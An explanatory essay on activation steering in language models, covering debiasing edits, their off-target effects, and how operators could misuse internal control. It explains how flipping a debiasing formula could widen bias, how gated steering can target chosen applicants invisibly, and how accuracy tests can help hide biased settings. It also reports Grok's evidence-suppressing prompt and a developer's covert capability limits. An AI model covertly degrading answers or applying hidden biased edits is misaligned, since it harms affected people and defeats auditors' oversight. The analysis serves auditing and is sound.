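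The effect of each detail was hard to predict. When the commercial models had to reason before answering, the gap under Meta's description disappeared, but it came back when the researchers also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of a similar size remained after the researchers deleted the passages praising diversity from Meta's page, so those passages don't seem to explain the direction of the bias. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

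Reading the models' reasoning would not have exposed the problem. Claude 4 Sonnet had a gap of 10 to 11 points in one setting, and Karvonen and Marks examined the 63 CVs on which its decision changed with the candidate's apparent race and gender. The model never cited either as a factor in its reasoning. In one example, it accepted a CV under the name Tamika Williams and rejected the same CV under the name Todd Baker. Both times it noted a career spent mostly in the military and government, but it called Williams's skills transferable and doubted that Baker's background would put him in the top tier.

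### The edit and its cost

To remove the gaps, Karvonen and Marks used affine editing on the four open models, for race and gender together. They averaged the activations for each group, subtracted one average from the other to get a direction v, found the midpoint c between the two groups, and moved every candidate's projection p to c:

h′ = h + (c − p)v

If c is 50, candidates with projections of 53 and 47 both end up at 50. The edit reduced the gaps in interview rates to under 1 point in most cases and under 2.5 in all.

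Changing the formula's plus sign to a minus could turn the repair into an abuse. It would double each candidate's distance from the midpoint, moving 53 to 56 and 47 to 44. Karvonen and Marks did not test whether this would widen the gap in decisions, but an operator who already has v and c could easily test it.

The edit had worse side effects in some models than in others. The table shows their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the share of candidates they accepted when the prompts included realistic details.

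| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to the correction of bias, but the edit probably also made Gemma-3 12B more lenient in general. Closing a 12-point racial gap by raising white candidates to the rate for Black candidates would lift the average acceptance rate by 6 points. Closing an equally large gender gap in the same way would add about 6 more, and the total would still be less than the actual rise of 13.5 points. With simple prompts, where the models had little bias to correct, acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points, so a test on simple prompts would have missed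 the shift. A lender whose approvals rose by 13.5 points after a fairness edit could make many loans it didn't intend to make.

Hiding names doesn't always hide race, so the researchers also tested anonymised CVs with one added line saying that the candidate belonged to a college's alumni technology network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or predominantly white (Georgetown or Emory), and the models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse. In this test and another with a demand for top candidates, the racial gaps reached 7.6 points despite the anti-bias instructions, and the edit again brought them below 2.5. The edit used the same directions as before, which came from scenarios that never relied on these colleges. Its success suggests that the models were inferring race from the college, although colleges also differ in prestige and in the subjects they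 are known for.

The college test only partly shows whether an edit can remove a racial clue and keep the credential. After the edit, the models treated the two kinds of college about equally, but they could have counted both as credentials or ignored both. A third version of each CV, with no college, would have helped show which.

### When an edit doesn't carry over

Karvonen and Marks's directions worked on prompts very different from the scenarios that produced them. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) reports less success with two smaller models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The study used invented profiles of college and job applicants whose names suggested one of four racial groups. In admissions, Gemma accepted 62% of applicants with white names and 50% with Black names.

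Nguyen and Tan trained a set of directions to carry race, rather than subtracting averages. Copying the activations along those directions from one applicant to another was meant to change the decision as swapping their names would, and at the best layer it gave the matching decision 85% of the time. The set covered 500 of Gemma's 2,048 dimensions. They then gave every applicant the same average values in those dimensions. Their measure of bias, how much the decision on one profile varies with the racial group of the name, fell by about 58% in admissions and 38% in hiring.

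The directions from admissions also reduced bias in hiring by 63%. But when the researchers presented the admissions profiles as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph, the same edit cut Gemma's acceptance rate from 41% to 4%. The bias measure alone would not have revealed this problem. It still improved by two thirds, because a model that rejects nearly everyone can't treat groups very differently. In Llama, the edit reduced bias in admissions but not in hiring, and it did not carry over to any of the new settings.

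A steering edit can also make the bias worse. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran, 2026) uses TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, on two datasets. One holds records of 6,172 defendants from Broward County, the source of the COMPAS data, and the model predicts who will reoffend. The other describes young children who might have a urinary infection.

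For each person, the researchers made a second record with a different race and measured how far the model's predicted probability moved. Some second records changed only race. In others, a language model also changed any features it identified as affected by race. The researchers computed steering vectors from the difference in activations between the original and second records. This gave four vectors, two from each table, and they tested each on both tables.

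At the strength the researchers chose, the racial difference in predictions shrank in seven of the eight combinations, by 1.8 to 15.4 percentage points. The largest reduction also lowered accuracy by 5.5 points. In the eighth, steering widened the difference by 16.5 points. That vector came from defendants' records in which only race had changed, and the researchers were testing it on the same table. It reduced the difference slightly at strengths up to about 40 but increased it at 75. On the children's records, the same vector at the same strength reduced the difference by 12.5 points, so a test on those records alone would not have revealed the problem.

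Anderson and colleagues suspect that the failure came from changing race without changing features closely correlated with it. This can make the records unrealistic, and the resulting vector may partly represent how unrealistic they are. The vectors from records that a language model had adjusted gave smaller reductions, of 1.8 to 8.8 points, with little or no loss of accuracy.

The type of edit may matter as well. Karvonen and Marks moved every projection to a midpoint, whereas adding a vector at a fixed strength can overshoot. Nguyen and Tan also used an average as the target, but they edited a single layer at the last token, with directions trained on one style of prompt. Their 500 dimensions could easily have included information about the prompt's format or the decision itself. Karvonen and Marks used one direction per attribute at each layer, drawn from more than a hundred varied scenarios,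 and edited the whole model. The breadth of that edit may also explain why it worked while Ahsan and Wallace's ablation of a few race features barely reduced bias in clinical notes. Model size may matter too, since Karvonen and Marks used models with 12 to 27 billion weights and Nguyen and Tan used models with 2 to 3 billion. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

A method that usually reduces bias can have much less effect on a new test. In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025) computed steering vectors for eight kinds of social bias and tuned them on the BBQ questions. The vectors improved scores by an average of 12.8% on BBQ, 8.3% on a second benchmark and 1% on a third. They did better than anti-bias prompts on all three benchmarks, so the method can still help an honest operator, but the operator has to check it on the decisions it will affect.

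### Off-target effects that averages can hide

A lower bias score doesn't always mean steering has reduced the bias. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, by Raedler, Li and colleagues, compared models before and after fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to particular uses. Steering suppressed stereotyped answers in the models without fine-tuning, as intended, but in the fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs. The total scores hid this difference.

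Suppose a model answers 100 questions with 40 stereotyped answers, 40 fair ones and 20 irrelevant ones, and steering then turns 10 of the irrelevant answers into 5 stereotyped and 5 fair ones. A benchmark that counts only fair answers would record an improvement from 40% to 45%, even though stereotyped answers had also risen from 40% to 45%. Raedler and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning squeezes a model's activations into fewer directions, which would make it harder to change one behaviour without disturbing others. Most deployed models have had some fine-tuning, so an edit tested on the original model may have more side effects on the finished one.

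Anthropic had already found in 2024 that a feature could shift answers on subjects its label didn't suggest. Later benchmarks measure such effects more systematically. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, applied five steering methods to three open models and tested them on 17 datasets. They summarised off-target effects as

entanglement = √(average of (score after − score before)²)

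where the average covers all the tests that the steering wasn't aimed at.

Attempts to reduce bias had modest success, scoring below 20% on the researchers' measure of effectiveness, perhaps because the models already did well on the bias tests. Reasoning scores hardly changed, with entanglement below 2%. Social behaviours such as flattering the user were the most easily disrupted, with performance falling by 76% in the worst case. Steering Qwen-2.5-7B to answer BBQ questions with less bias could also make it worse at rejecting openly hateful statements about groups. Steering to reduce false statements moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right.

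The formula can hide a serious failure. If one of 16 other tests falls by 40 points and the rest don't move, entanglement is √(1600 ÷ 16), or 10 points. Someone who saw only that figure might expect a small change on every test. The formula also squares each change, so it doesn't distinguish an improvement from a decline of the same size. An auditor therefore needs the result of each test.

Tests that use only ordinary prompts can miss an important weakness, even when an auditor has every result. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) steered four open models to rely on a passage in the prompt over what they had learned in training. A lender might legitimately want something similar, so that its model relies on the applicant's file. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B, steered with a direction found by subtracting averages.

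| Test | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a passage that contradicts its memory | 35% | 52% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 55% | 62% |
| Answers correctly with no passage | 49% | 48% |
| Answers correctly despite an irrelevant passage | 46% | 25% |

The last row shows that the model also became easier to distract, though the first three would reassure most engineers. For example, one question was who won the American college basketball championship in 1994, and the irrelevant passage named the 1996 winner. Accuracy on such questions fell by 10 to 25 points in all four models with all five steering methods. The lender's steered model might similarly give too much weight to a document about a different loan. Goyal and Daumé also found that steering a model for a harmless purpose can weaken its other safeguards.

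In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) test whether a steering method controls its target, preserves other abilities and keeps working when the prompt changes. They choose one strength for each method in advance and keep it for every test, as an operator normally would after deployment. In one test of whether Llama-2-7B-Chat could avoid making things up, the model chose the intended answer 58% of the time without steering. Subtracting averages raised this to 84%, but two methods based on the main patterns of variation in the activations lowered it to 28%. Subtracting averages raised Qwen2.5-7B's rate only from 52% to 56%.

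Steering also became less effective when Ding and colleagues changed the prompt. In the same test, steering with subtracted averages gave Llama-2-7B-Chat a control score of 0.78 on ordinary prompts, compared with 0.59 for the unsteered model. The score fell to 0.67 when the prompt gave the model a role to play. An employer could therefore test a fairness edit, later reword the job description, and no longer have the level of protection it measured.

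### Predicting and limiting side effects

Side effects are often small when the steering is gentle. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) measures them in a model with 1.5 billion weights at strengths from 10 to 40. The KL divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions shifted, rose from 0.02 at the weakest setting to 0.30 at the strongest. At a strength of 20, steering helped on 10.2% of inputs and hurt on none, while the general knowledge score fell from 42.3% to 40.0%, a drop small enough to be chance. Steering in a random direction at the same strength caused more than half as much disturbance, so pushing hard in almost any direction seems to disturb the model's predictions.

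As a simple precaution, an engineer can use this measure to reject any edit that shifts the model's predictions too far on ordinary prompts. When Siu and colleagues removed such a check, off-target effects usually grew, and often more than doubled. An engineer can also steer the model only on inputs that seem relevant. This worked well for several purposes but poorly for bias, probably because prompts that involve bias look much like ordinary ones, so it is hard to detect when an edit meant to protect job applicants is needed.

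Predicting which behaviours an edit will disturb would be better still. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) traces unintended effects to groups of directions that several behaviours share. If this is right, the engineer at the invented lender could check whether the direction for neighbourhood overlaps with those for income and repayment history before editing anything. The check would cover only the features the engineer had thought to look for. The paper also warns that someone could exploit the same overlaps to influence harmful behaviours, or ones that seem safe.

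*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a check to run after an edit. The method compares a model's answers before and after the edit, searches for differences that nobody specified in advance, and uses statistical tests to limit false alarms. This could reveal a problem the engineer hadn't imagined, but only if the test prompts bring it out. It can also catch problems missed by the first approach, which is still useful because it can rule out a bad edit early.

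### Who would benefit from better precision

Imprecise control is a bigger obstacle for honest operators than for people misusing it. An employer that edits a model to treat candidates fairly has to avoid harming anyone else, including people its tests don't cover. The manager at the invented lender can accept some unintended harm.

The work on context grounding suggests that this damage can still expose the manager. When the researchers suppressed the relevant direction in one trained version of the model, the share of answers without a clear decision rose from 27% to 41%. If a lender suppressed repayment history in a similar way, its model might fail to give clear decisions on applications it used to decide easily.

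More precise edits would make honest use safer and misuse harder to notice. The engineer could remove the effect of neighbourhood without damaging the effect of repayment history, and the manager could strengthen the effect of neighbourhood without changing anything else. A paired test of the deployed model could still reveal the manager's edit, because even a perfectly precise edit has to change the decisions it targets. Auditors who rely on overall accuracy or odd-looking answers would be the most likely to miss it, because a precise edit could have almost no effect on either.

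## What internal control adds to prompts and retraining

In Tripathy and Buckmann's study, prompts and very small adapters were enough to bias mortgage decisions, so the manager at the invented lender may not need interpretability to make a model ignore good repayment records. Internal control adds to the danger only if it is stronger or cheaper than prompts and retraining, takes less skill, leaves fewer traces, or is easier to switch on for chosen cases.

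### Strength

The standard comparison comes from Stanford. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tried to make two open Google models, Gemma-2 2B and Gemma-2 9B, work a given concept into their answers to ordinary requests. They used hundreds of concepts, and a language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 on three counts: whether it contained the concept, whether it was relevant to the request, and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

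score = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

An answer with grades of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. If any grade is zero, the score is zero, so a method gets no credit for producing gibberish that contains the concept.

| Method | Average score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.894 |
| LoRA adapter | 0.615 |
| Steering with a specially trained direction | 0.543 |
| Steering with subtracted averages | 0.239 |
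| Steering with an SAE feature | 0.165 |

Prompts also improved more with model size, scoring about 0.71 on the smaller model and 1.07 on the larger one. Subtracted averages scored about 0.24 on both.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) have since narrowed the gap in *Steering LLMs?*. They suspected that poor labels had made the SAE features less effective, so they relabelled features using the tags that people attach to their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. The relabelled features steered Gemma-2 9B almost as well as the LoRA adapter, but not as well as a prompt. Jørgensen and Hansen add that prompts have an advantage because developers train these models to follow instructions.

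A steering method that imitates the effect of prompts has outscored them on AxBench. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, found that a prompt changes a model's activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others, whereas ordinary steering pushes equally on all of them. They trained a steering method to imitate the uneven pattern. It scored 0.871 on the smaller Gemma model, compared with 0.731 for prompts, and 1.120 on the larger one, compared with 1.075, but its answers on the smaller model were less relevant.

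For instructions about format, such as dividing an answer into sections, the best steering method did better than prompts in two of four models and worse in the other two. Combining steering with a prompt worked better than a prompt alone in all four. In Phi-3-mini, it raised the share of instructions followed from 72.5% to 89.8%. A misuser with access to both the prompt and the activations could use both.

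Whether prompting or steering works better also depends on the target. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, found that prompts scored higher on AxBench's topics, by 0.97 to 0.78 in Llama-3.1-8B, but their steering method scored higher on truthfulness, personality and emotion in all three models tested. Asking Gemma-2 9B to be truthful lowered its score for truthful and informative answers from 79.5 to 71.9, while steering raised it to 92.2. However, each prompt was a single short instruction, and a more careful one might have done better. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) also describes prompts as competitive with common steering methods when text quality is taken into account.

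The effect of steering may last longer in conversation than the effect of a prompt. Over 20 turns, the share of fluent, on-topic replies fell from 91% to 71% with a prompt and from 93% to 80% with the steering method of Xenos and colleagues. That would help someone slanting a chatbot's answers to the public, but not someone biasing loan decisions, which take only one turn each.

None of these tests measures whether a method can make a fact count for less, which is what the manager wants. AxBench rewards a model for adding a concept to its text, and *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) notes that many of the concepts are very narrow because they come from SAE labels. The benchmark also leaves out requests that a model might refuse, such as an explicit instruction to reject Black applicants. Internal control could have a real advantage there because steering doesn't depend on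 the model following an instruction, and Xenos and colleagues cite earlier work that used it to bypass refusals. But the manager could probably avoid a refusal by asking the model to "be strict with applicants from these postcodes".

### Cost and skill

Anyone who can describe the decision they want can write a prompt in a few minutes. Steering also takes little money or time. Wu and colleagues used 144 examples per concept and generated them for less than $0.00006 each, or less than a cent per concept. They also published ready-made directions for about 16,000 concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen could run their full experiment on one server within 24 hours for most of the sites they used.

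Getting the steering to work is harder. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 1.4 million steered answers from three small models, covering 150 concepts and a wide range of strengths. Only 11% to 23% of the answers, depending on the model and method, contained the concept and still answered the question coherently. An operator who tuned the strength would do better, since those figures include answers steered far too weakly or too strongly. But a strength that works for one model can be useless for another. With one of the two methods, Llama needed less than a twentieth of the strength that the other models did.

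Fan and colleagues also built a tool that predicts from the first few words whether an answer will succeed, so finding a good steering strength takes much less computation. Tools like this could reduce the skill that both honest and dishonest operators need.

A direction can also represent something other than what the operator intended, without the operator realising. Xenos and colleagues took about 90% of their examples from one group of topics and built directions from the averages. The directions pointed mostly towards the topic, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect match), and the steering score fell by 46%. With their own method, which filters out this kind of variation, the score fell by 12%. If the manager's examples of good repayment came mostly from wealthy areas, the resulting direction might represent wealth more than repayment. A prompt avoids this because it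 names the target in words.

Retraining needs suitable examples and a graphics processor, but many more engineers know how to retrain a model than how to control its internal features. Jørgensen and Hansen consider the extra risk from their method insignificant compared with ordinary fine-tuning. That judgement seems right for biased decisions too, in terms of strength, cost and skill. Wu and colleagues warn that better control could help people reinforce biases or manipulate information, but prompts gave the most control in their experiments.

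### The instruction that made Grok ignore its critics

For someone misusing a model, a prompt's main weakness is that people can read it. In February 2025, users of Grok 3, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, found an instruction in its system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a company gives a chatbot before any conversation. According to Al-Sibai's *Get Grokked*, a user had asked Grok who spread the most disinformation on X, Musk's social network, and demanded to see its instructions. Posts quoted in the Latin Times place the line in the part of the prompt that deals with search results. This makes it a plain case of evidence suppression, because it told the model to disregard sources for what they concluded.

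xAI confirmed the change and reversed it. Its cofounder Igor Babuschkin wrote that an employee had made the change without asking anyone, and that Musk was not involved, as Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reported. Babuschkin blamed a recent arrival from OpenAI who hadn't yet absorbed xAI's culture, and argued that the quick discovery showed the value of leaving prompts open to users. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) adds that xAI's review process had reportedly missed the change. It also points out that the same prompt told Grok never to display it, which Babuschkin described as a precaution against including it in answers by accident.

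Users would probably not have found an internal change in the same way. They might still have noticed that Grok had stopped criticising Musk, but its instructions would have looked normal. In a similar case two months later, in April 2025, The Decoder found that Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as the biggest spreaders of misinformation on X, even when a reporter rephrased the question. The Decoder took the consistency as a sign of deliberate modification, but had no instruction to quote. A new prompt, retraining or an internal edit could each have produced those answers.

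Grok's users could repeat a question and compare answers in public, but a rejected borrower gets one letter and can't read the lender's prompt. To the borrower, a prompt is therefore as well hidden as an internal edit. The difference between a prompt and an internal edit matters to people who can inspect the system, such as a colleague, an auditor or a court.

| Method | What an investigator might find | How the operator turns it off |
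|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The instruction, in ordinary language | Deletes the sentence |
| Retraining | Altered weights or an adapter, perhaps with the training examples | Reloads the old weights or removes the adapter |
| Steering | A list of several thousand numbers and the code that adds it to the activations | Sets the strength to zero |

Internal control may do more to hide the manager's intention than to hide the edit itself. A competent engineer who read the code would notice the steering, but would have to run tests to learn what the numbers do. Even then, the manager could call the edit a fairness adjustment that went wrong. That would be much harder to claim about a written instruction to "ignore the repayment history".

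### Hidden limits on selected requests

In June 2026 Anthropic, a leading AI company, announced that it might use steering without telling the affected users. The *System Card* (2026), a safety document released with its model Claude Fable 5, originally described a safeguard against requests for help with building cutting-edge AI models. Fable would still answer such requests, but less effectively, and users would not see the safeguard. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the passage on his blog. It lists "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning" as possible methods.

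The backlash began within hours. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that critics called the policy "secret sabotage", and that Anthropic apologised and decided to make the limits visible. TheZvi writes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that flagged requests now go openly to an older model.

The passage suggests that a developer can treat the three methods as interchangeable, though it doesn't establish which one Anthropic used. Users would not have seen the limits under any of them, because Anthropic controls everything between the user's question and the answer. The limits were not, however, a biased decision about a person.

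The public learned about the policy from Anthropic's own 319-page document. Without it, users might have taken a long time to notice the limits, because Anthropic expected them to affect only about 0.03% of traffic. Someone who sent 1,000 typical requests would have had a 74% chance of never triggering them. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) raises the worry that a company might respond to such a backlash by not disclosing the next hidden intervention.

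A lender could single out cases with much simpler tools. A few lines of ordinary code could check each applicant's postcode and add a hostile instruction to the prompt for some of them. Retraining could teach a model to treat those applicants differently as well. Internal control offers a less obvious way to do it, because the activations themselves can set the strength of the steering. Heyman and Vandeputte use this form:

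new activation = h + α × max(0, h·w + b) × v

Here v is the steering direction, α is the overall strength, and w and b are learned in training. Suppose h·w is 3 for an applicant from the disfavoured area and 0.5 for one from across town, and b is −1. The middle term is then 2 for the first applicant and 0 for the second, so the edit affects only the first, even though the code contains no list of postcodes. Heyman and Vandeputte built this method to imitate prompts and did not test it on decisions about people. It might often pick the wrong applicants, since Siu and colleagues had trouble detecting which inputs needed steering against bias.

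### Who has access, and why they might misuse it

Steering requires access to a model's activations, so nobody can apply it directly through a service that only exchanges text, as Xenos and colleagues point out. This rules out ordinary users of closed models, but several other groups could do it. The motives in the table are hypothetical.

| Who | What they can change | Hypothetical motive |
|---|---|---|
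| The model's developer | Weights, activations and system prompt, for every customer | Public information: to soften answers about its own safety record while lawmakers debate regulation |
| A company running an open-weight model | Everything in its own copy | Insurance: to pay fewer claims by making doctors' supporting letters count for less |
| A software vendor that hosts a model for other firms | Everything in the copy its clients use | Hiring: to please employers by marking down applicants with career breaks, many of them mothers |
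| An employee of any of these | Whatever their permissions allow | Lending: to earn a bonus for low default rates by making neighbourhood count for more |

A vendor that passes text to another company's closed model can change the prompt but not the activations, just like an ordinary user. A vendor that hosts its own model can also change the activations. The employer sees a score for each candidate and may believe the system is fair, while the candidates may not know that the vendor exists.

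The Grok case is the best evidence about employees. If Babuschkin's account is right, one employee changed what a widely used chatbot told the public, believing it would help. The account should be treated with some caution, because a company under criticism has an obvious reason to blame an individual. But whether the employee acted alone or the company was protecting its owner, the case supports the premise that people with access can have a motive.

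FiLoRA would let more people control a model's internal features, because its gates respond to ordinary language. A loan officer with no technical training could type an instruction to disregard repayment history. An applicant probably couldn't do the same by hiding an instruction in the application, if the lender keeps the application separate from the text that sets the gates.

Most of the people in the table have easier options than steering. An insurer that wants to pay less can write stricter rules, and a manager can use a prompt if nobody else reads it. Steering becomes attractive when someone else reads the prompts. If regulators routinely inspected prompts but never tested the models, a determined misuser would have a reason to switch to steering.

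## What fixed labels and training-only signals can and cannot ensure

In the same statement that warns about misuse, Chung and colleagues say that several of FiLoRA's design choices "partially mitigate" the risk. The method leaves the model's inputs and task unchanged. All evaluation uses fixed labels, which are the original correct answers and give testers a standard for checking an edited model. The method uses proxy labels, which are substitute answers built from superficial cues, only in training.

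These design choices in FiLoRA are good experimental controls, which hold everything else constant so that researchers can tell what caused a result. If a film's poster had changed along with the instruction, nobody could tell which had changed the model's answer. A safeguard against misuse limits what someone can do with the finished system or makes misuse easier to catch. A design choice can do both, but FiLoRA's mostly help researchers interpret the results.

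### Why they do little to stop a misuser

The argument for that judgement has four premises:

1. A safeguard against misuse has to prevent a harmful edit, make it more costly or make it easier to detect.
2. Leaving the inputs and the task unchanged does none of these, because internal control doesn't need to change either.
3. Fixed labels expose a harmful edit only if someone tests the edited system and looks for the right errors.
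4. Keeping proxy labels out of the deployed system doesn't remove what the model learned from them.

The first premise is close to a definition. A careful paper may lead other honest developers to test their models properly, which probably does some good, but it won't restrain a manager who wants to turn away people from one part of town.

On the second premise, unchanged inputs help the manager, since every application on file looks normal. The task is also only partly unchanged, because FiLoRA keeps the same list of genres and the same training formula throughout but changes which answer the training rewards. The proxy labels agreed with the correct ones for 68% of the films, and for 61% and 59% of the recordings in the two emotion datasets. A lender could do the same by keeping the answers "approve" and "deny" while rewarding its model for denying people with good records.

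The third and fourth premises need more argument, because fixed labels can catch some harmful edits and a training signal can be harmless once it is removed.

### Two settings with the same accuracy

Suppose the invented lender has two groups of 500 applicants. In each group, 300 people would repay a loan and 200 would not. The lender can run its model at either of two internal settings.

| | Setting 1, each group | Setting 2, group A | Setting 2, group B |
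|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay but denied | 45 of 300 (15%) | 15 of 300 (5%) | 75 of 300 (25%) |
| Would not repay but approved | 30 of 200 (15%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 0 of 200 (0%) |
| Approved | 285 of 500 (57%) | 345 of 500 (69%) | 225 of 500 (45%) |
| Correct decisions | 425 of 500 (85%) | 425 of 500 (85%) | 425 of 500 (85%) |

Accuracy is 85% at both settings, overall and in each group. But at setting 2, a creditworthy person in group B is five times as likely to be refused a loan as one in group A, while at setting 1 the two are equally likely to be refused. Switching between the settings changes the decision for at least 120 of the 1,000 applicants.

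The harm shows up in the fixed labels only when someone breaks down the errors by both type and group. Across the two groups combined, the lender wrongly denies 90 people, wrongly approves 60, and approves 57% of all applicants at either setting, so splitting the errors by type alone wouldn't reveal the change.

Approval rates by group would also look suspicious, and calculating them requires no labels. But the lender could reply that group B is riskier. The labels refute this, because 300 people in each group would repay. This makes the labels valuable evidence, but they are almost useless if the auditor accepts a single accuracy figure instead of asking for the full breakdown.

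Fixed labels can even help a manager who wants to favour group A. The manager could try many steering strengths, discard any that lowered accuracy on those labels, and deploy the most biased setting that remained. The accuracy test would then help the manager find edits that are hard to notice.

### How often could this happen?

The exact match in accuracy is contrived, but a near match would be enough, and FiLoRA's data suggest that one is plausible. On one measure, spurious features alone separated the labels nearly as well as core features did. Chung and colleagues also ranked groups of features by how closely they were associated with the correct labels, and several of the top 20 groups consisted mostly of spurious features. In one of the emotion datasets, superficial visual features were more closely associated with the labels than the small facial movements that express emotion. However,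 these results describe the data rather than a model's accuracy.

In *GUIDE*, a successor to FiLoRA, Han, Chung and colleagues (2026) asked a model questions about photographs and told it to focus either on actions and relationships or on appearance. The two instructions produced the same answer in 93.8% of cases. To find out what the model relied on, the researchers disrupted one kind of evidence at a time, for instance by recolouring clothes or masking objects, and measured how much the answer's probability changed. The size of that change differed between the two instructions by an average of 0.19 on a logarithmic scale, or about a fifth of the answer's probability.

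If two settings agree on 93.8% of answers, their accuracy can't differ by more than 6.2 percentage points. A test that only scores answers would therefore miss most of this shift in reliance. Han and colleagues warn that suppressing evidence "could unintentionally hide undesirable biases" while the outputs stay similar.

If a lender's model gives nearly the same answers under different settings, the harm would fall mainly on applicants whose evidence is mixed. An applicant with a good record from a wealthy area will probably be approved whether the model relies on the record or the area, but an applicant with an equally good record from a poor area may not be. If the settings disagreed on 6.2% of 10,000 applications, that would affect 620 people, who could easily come mostly from the same few neighbourhoods. GUIDE's photographs can't show whether this happens in lending, but they do show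 that similar answers are weak evidence of similar reasons.

### When the correct answers are the problem

Fixed labels are only as good as the records they come from. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The software used each patient's predicted cost as a substitute for how much care the patient needed. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. At the score that automatically qualified a patient for the programme, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic conditions than white patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

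The software predicted costs about equally well for both racial groups, so its accuracy would have looked good even when broken down by race, as long as cost was the label. Fixed labels could also make an improvement look harmful. If an engineer had used internal control to make the model rely less on past spending and more on illness, its cost predictions would probably have become less accurate. An auditor who treated the original labels as the truth would have recommended undoing the edit.

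Lenders also never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid. At setting 2, the invented lender would see 60 defaults among its 345 borrowers in group A and none among its 225 in group B. The 75 creditworthy people it turned away in group B would be missing from its records, so the table's most important row would be empty. An analyst might still notice that a group with no defaults has probably been held to too high a standard.

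Even perfect labels don't determine how a model should treat each individual. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020) compared models that predict reoffending from the COMPAS data. A model only 1% less accurate than the best one made a different prediction for over 17% of people. A defendant's prediction could therefore depend on which of two similarly accurate models a court uses.

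In *Model Multiplicity*, Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) argue that when several models are equally accurate, an organisation can choose the one that treats groups more fairly without giving up accuracy. They also worry that a rejected person may have no good explanation for why the organisation used this model and not another that would have accepted them. Internal control makes it easier to choose either a fairer or a less fair model, since an operator can move between such models by changing a number. The fixed labels can rule out inaccurate models, but someone still has to justify the choice among the accurate ones.

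### The case for keeping these design choices

These design choices still offer some protection. Without fixed labels, an operator could grade an edited model against whatever the edit was meant to achieve. For example, a film model that had learned FiLoRA's proxy labels perfectly would score 100% against them, but only about 68% against the correct genres. A lender that kept its original labels couldn't present such a large drop in accuracy as an improvement. Fixed labels also limit hidden harm, because an edit that makes decisions much worse overall will lower accuracy even if nobody checks the results by group.

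Unchanged inputs preserve evidence that an investigator might otherwise never find. If the manager suppressed repayment records inside the model instead of deleting them from the applicants' files, the files would still contain them. The investigator could switch off the edit, score the same applications again and list everyone whose decision changed. This comparison is fair if the task is also unchanged, because the model chooses between the same two answers each time.

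Honest operators benefit most from the experimental controls, which safeguard them against accidents. The engineer who accidentally damages the repayment direction could find out by running the model on labelled applications. An outsider could also use the controls to detect abuse by the manager, but only with access to the system. Chung and colleagues claim only that their choices partly reduce the risk, which seems fair for accidents.

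Fixed labels ensure less in the paper's own experiment, because they can reveal problems only in settings that someone scores, and the paper doesn't report accuracy for the instruction to ignore core evidence.

### Three uses of a training signal

The remaining safeguard is that FiLoRA uses proxy labels only in training. Whether this is reassuring depends on how training uses them. Suppose the invented lender has a list of guesses, based only on neighbourhood, about who will repay.

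The lender could use the list to measure its model, by checking each night how often the model's decisions match the guesses. Deleting the list would not change the model. The lender could also use the list to train the model, by rewarding decisions that match the guesses. Deleting the list afterwards would not undo the training, because its effects would already be in the weights. Finally, the lender could use the list to train a gate that turns the neighbourhood-based behaviour up or down, and leave that gate in the deployed system. Anyone who could set the gate could then bring the behaviour back, even after the list was deleted.

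The first version of the FiLoRA paper calls the proxy labels a "training-time diagnostic tool", which suggests measurement. The later version calls them an "intervention signal", which is more accurate because they are training targets that shape the adapters and determine how the gates respond to each instruction. Both the adapters and the gates remain in use after training. An operator who instructs the model to judge films by their posters will therefore get the behaviour it learned from the proxy labels, even if those labels have been deleted.

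This is deliberate, since FiLoRA is meant to let people redirect a model in use without retraining it, so confining the labels to training protects very little. It ensures that no one has to supply a proxy label for each new film, and that the model's answer isn't simply a copy of one.

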